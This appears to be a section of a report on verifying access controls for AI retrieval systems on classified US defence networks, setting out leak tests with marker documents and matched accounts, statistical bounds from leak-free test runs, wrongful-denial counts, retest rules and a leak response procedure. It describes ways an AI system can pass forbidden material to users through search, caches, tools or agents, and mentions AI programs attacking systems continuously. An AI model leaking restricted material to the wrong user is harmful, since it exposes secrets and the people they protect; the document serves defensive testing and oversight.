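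The deadline still stood in November 2026. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, said that month that operating such a network was "non-trivial" and that commands would fail at it without training (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). His agency did not yet have a builder for its replacement identity service, which it calls the "critical first layer" of zero trust. On 3 December, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) reported a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. There seems to be no public count of the systems that have reached the target level.

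Intelligence agencies have a shared repository of authorisations, which ODNI announced in March 2026. It is meant to let one agency reuse another's tests of an application, according to CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* (2026). ODNI does not appear to have said how many authorisations it holds or whether any cover AI systems.

An official can reuse another agency's evidence that the software is sound, but not its evidence about who can read what, because the labels, accounts and documents are different. ODNI's directive states that accepting another agency's approval "does not confer data reciprocity", and advises agencies to test any differences in configuration. A network could also meet the zero trust target level while an AI application on it searches with the wrong person's access rights.

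### Six tests of access

People who did not build the system should run these tests, first on a copy filled with invented reports and then on the live system with a few harmless ones. The testers need the record of which passages the search returned as well as the model's answers. The system fails the test if a forbidden passage enters the model's input, even if the answer never mentions it.

Testers create two matched accounts that differ in only one attribute, such as nationality, and ask the same questions from both. The test passes if the search results differ only in the passages that this attribute controls. If the results are identical when they should differ, the testers check whether the application received the attribute. If it did, the filter is ignoring the attribute; otherwise, the fault is in the identity service or the connection to it.

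A marker document is an invented report containing a word and a fact that appear nowhere else, such as a made-up depot with 4,172 fuel drums. Testers label it so that only one group has access. Members of that group must be able to find it, and nobody else may receive any part of it, including a paraphrase. Testers check the members' access too, because outsiders would also fail to find a marker that was never indexed. If an outsider gets the marker through search, its label was probably lost or the filter failed. If she gets it only through a shared workspace or a connected tool, that route has no enforcement point.

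Testers can ask a question that only a forbidden document answers. For example, the port logistics analyst asks when a ship will sail, and the date appears only in a report in compartment C, which she may not read. Testers run the question with that report in the index and again after removing it. The system should retrieve the same passages for her both times, and neither answer should give the date. If the passages don't contain the date but the answer does, the date came from a cache, saved memory, the model's weights or a lucky guess. Putting an invented date that is hard to guess in the report helps rule out luck.

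This test checks whether the system enforces a permission change during an open session. An analyst in compartment C asks a question, a security officer removes her from the compartment, and she asks again without logging out. The system passes if it stops using C's reports within the agreed time and hides them in her saved conversation. If she still has access after a new login, the change never reached the application. If she has access only in the open session, the system is relying on stored attributes. If she can read the reports only in the old conversation, the application does not recheck saved material.

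To test relabelling, testers move a marker document into a tighter compartment and time how long its former readers can still retrieve it, which should be within the agreed limit. If the document store blocks them but the AI system does not, the index has an old copy of the label or a cache has an old answer. Testers should also relax a label and confirm that the new readers can find the document. They should repeat these checks regularly, because the department's planned trial of AI-assisted classification could make label changes more frequent.

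One test checks whether the logs can trace an answer to a person. An investigator receives one sentence from the answer and must identify who asked for it, which reports it drew on and who else received them, using only the records and without the developers' help. If the trail ends at a service account, the application did not pass on the user's identity. If it ends at an agent, the record of who delegated the task is missing. ODNI's directive requires assessors to check with insider threat offices that the records of shared systems meet investigators' needs.

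### What no leaks can prove

Suppose 3,000 questions produce no leak. If each question had a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 tests the bound is about 0.1%. At a million queries a day, a system with that leakage rate would produce 1,000 leaks a day:

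| Tests without a leak | 95% upper bound | Leaks a day still possible at a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures assume that real queries are as likely to cause a leak as the test questions. If only 1% of real queries touch on forbidden material and the rest cannot leak, the bound from 3,000 tests falls to 10 leaks a day. Arceo and Narsing's filter leaked nothing in 300 questions, which by itself is only enough to support an upper bound of 1% on its leak rate.

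Tests are rarely independent. A team may reach 3,000 by writing 100 questions and rewording each one 30 times. All 30 versions use the same account, document and rule, so they tend to pass or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between versions of the same question and m is the number of versions, then:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide as much information as about 194 independent tests, and the bound rises to 1.5%. If the versions always agree, the tests are equivalent to 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3%.

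Access faults also tend to affect particular combinations of attributes. A filter might work for every compartment except one whose name contains a hyphen. Testers would miss this fault however many questions they asked about the other compartments, so they learn more by testing each label once than by rewording a question about the same label. A random sample also does not represent an insider who tries different routes until one works.

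### Checking the rule by inspection

Reviewers can read an access rule that sits outside the model, and software can test it on every case. Sandhu's military example has 1,024 possible labels, so comparing every user label with every document label takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 checks, which a computer can finish in seconds. If every result is correct, there is no leakage rate left to estimate for that comparison.

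Nobody can check a language model's answer to every possible question, because the number of questions is practically unlimited. If the model itself decides who may know what, the official has only a measured rate to rely on, and published rates range from under 1% to 50%.

Inspecting the rule cannot reveal that a report has the wrong label, or that the documents can be reached by a route the reviewers didn't know about. The running program may also differ from the one they read. A digital fingerprint can confirm that the two match, and marker documents can expose a forgotten route. The official therefore needs both a complete inspection of the rule and tests of everything connected to it.

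### Measuring wrongful denials

Testers should also use each account to ask questions it is entitled to have answered, and count the refusals and missing passages. Missing passages are harder to notice because the user sees an ordinary answer with something left out. One way to detect them is to choose reports that an analyst can open directly in the document store and check whether the AI system can find them for her.

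If a system receives a million queries a day that should be permitted, a wrongful denial rate of 2% means 20,000 denials. People who need the material will look for another way to get it. They may borrow a token, upload the report to a shared workspace, or ask a colleague with wider access to run the search. Each of these moves the material outside the rule the official approved, so a strict filter can cause leaks that no test of the filter would detect.

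The results need to be broken down by group. An average of 2% could hide a rate of 40% for exchange officers if they make up a twentieth of the users and nobody else is affected. The official should set a limit for denials before the tests begin, alongside the limit for leaks. Otherwise, developers under pressure to show no leaks can tighten the filter until the system is of little use.

### When to test again

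The department's process requires a review after a "significant" change, but Carroll notes that nobody has defined the word precisely. A programme manager with an urgent update can call it minor and release it, or wait months for a review. An official can avoid this by listing the changes that require a retest in the conditions of the approval:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Questions that need a forbidden document; wrongful denials; any check that a model performs |
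| New data source | A sample of its labels, by hand; markers planted in the new source; relabelling |
| New user group | Matched accounts for each attribute the group brings; denials for that group |
| New tool or AI agent | Markers that the tool could reach; the log trace |
| New filter or identity service | All six tests and the inspection |

A new model should not change which passages the search returns, as long as the search program stays the same. If the marker results change after a model update, somebody has also altered something else.

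ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025) notes that continuous authorisation can depend on events as well as on time. An operator can run the marker and matched-account tests automatically every night to catch changes that nobody reported. Carroll recommends using AI programs to attack a system continuously throughout its life, but warns that collecting the weaknesses they find in one place would create a valuable target. On a classified AI system, the attacking program would also need tight permissions, since a successful attack gives it real secrets.

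### When material reaches the wrong user

Suppose the port analyst asks about fuel and the answer includes a convoy's departure date from compartment C. A sound response would go like this:

1. **Report it.** She tells the security office and does not copy, forward or delete the answer.
2. **Close the route.** The operator shuts off the faulty index or tool. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the operator stops the whole system.
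3. **Save the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, filter settings and labels before they repair anything.
4. **Find everyone affected.** Investigators look for other answers that used the same passage, then for other passages that the same fault could have exposed.
5. **Tell the owner of the report.** The owner judges the damage and may need to move the convoy's date. If the report came from an ally, the ally has to know too.
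6. **Remove the copies.** These may be in saved conversations, caches, shared workspaces, exports and backups. The log has to survive as evidence, so it takes the passage's label.
7. **Repair and retest.** The team adds the case to its regular tests, and the authorising official decides whether the system may resume.

The sixth step takes much more work if the material was above the network's level. A Top Secret passage on the Secret network makes every server and backup that holds it Top Secret until staff clean or destroy the storage. If material crosses between two compartments on the same network by mistake, the equipment usually remains usable, and the analyst at least has a clearance.

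The operator should not punish someone for reading the answer, since that person may be the only one who knows about the leak. If the owner of the report cannot tell from the logs who received the passage, the owner has to assume that everyone with access to the faulty route did.
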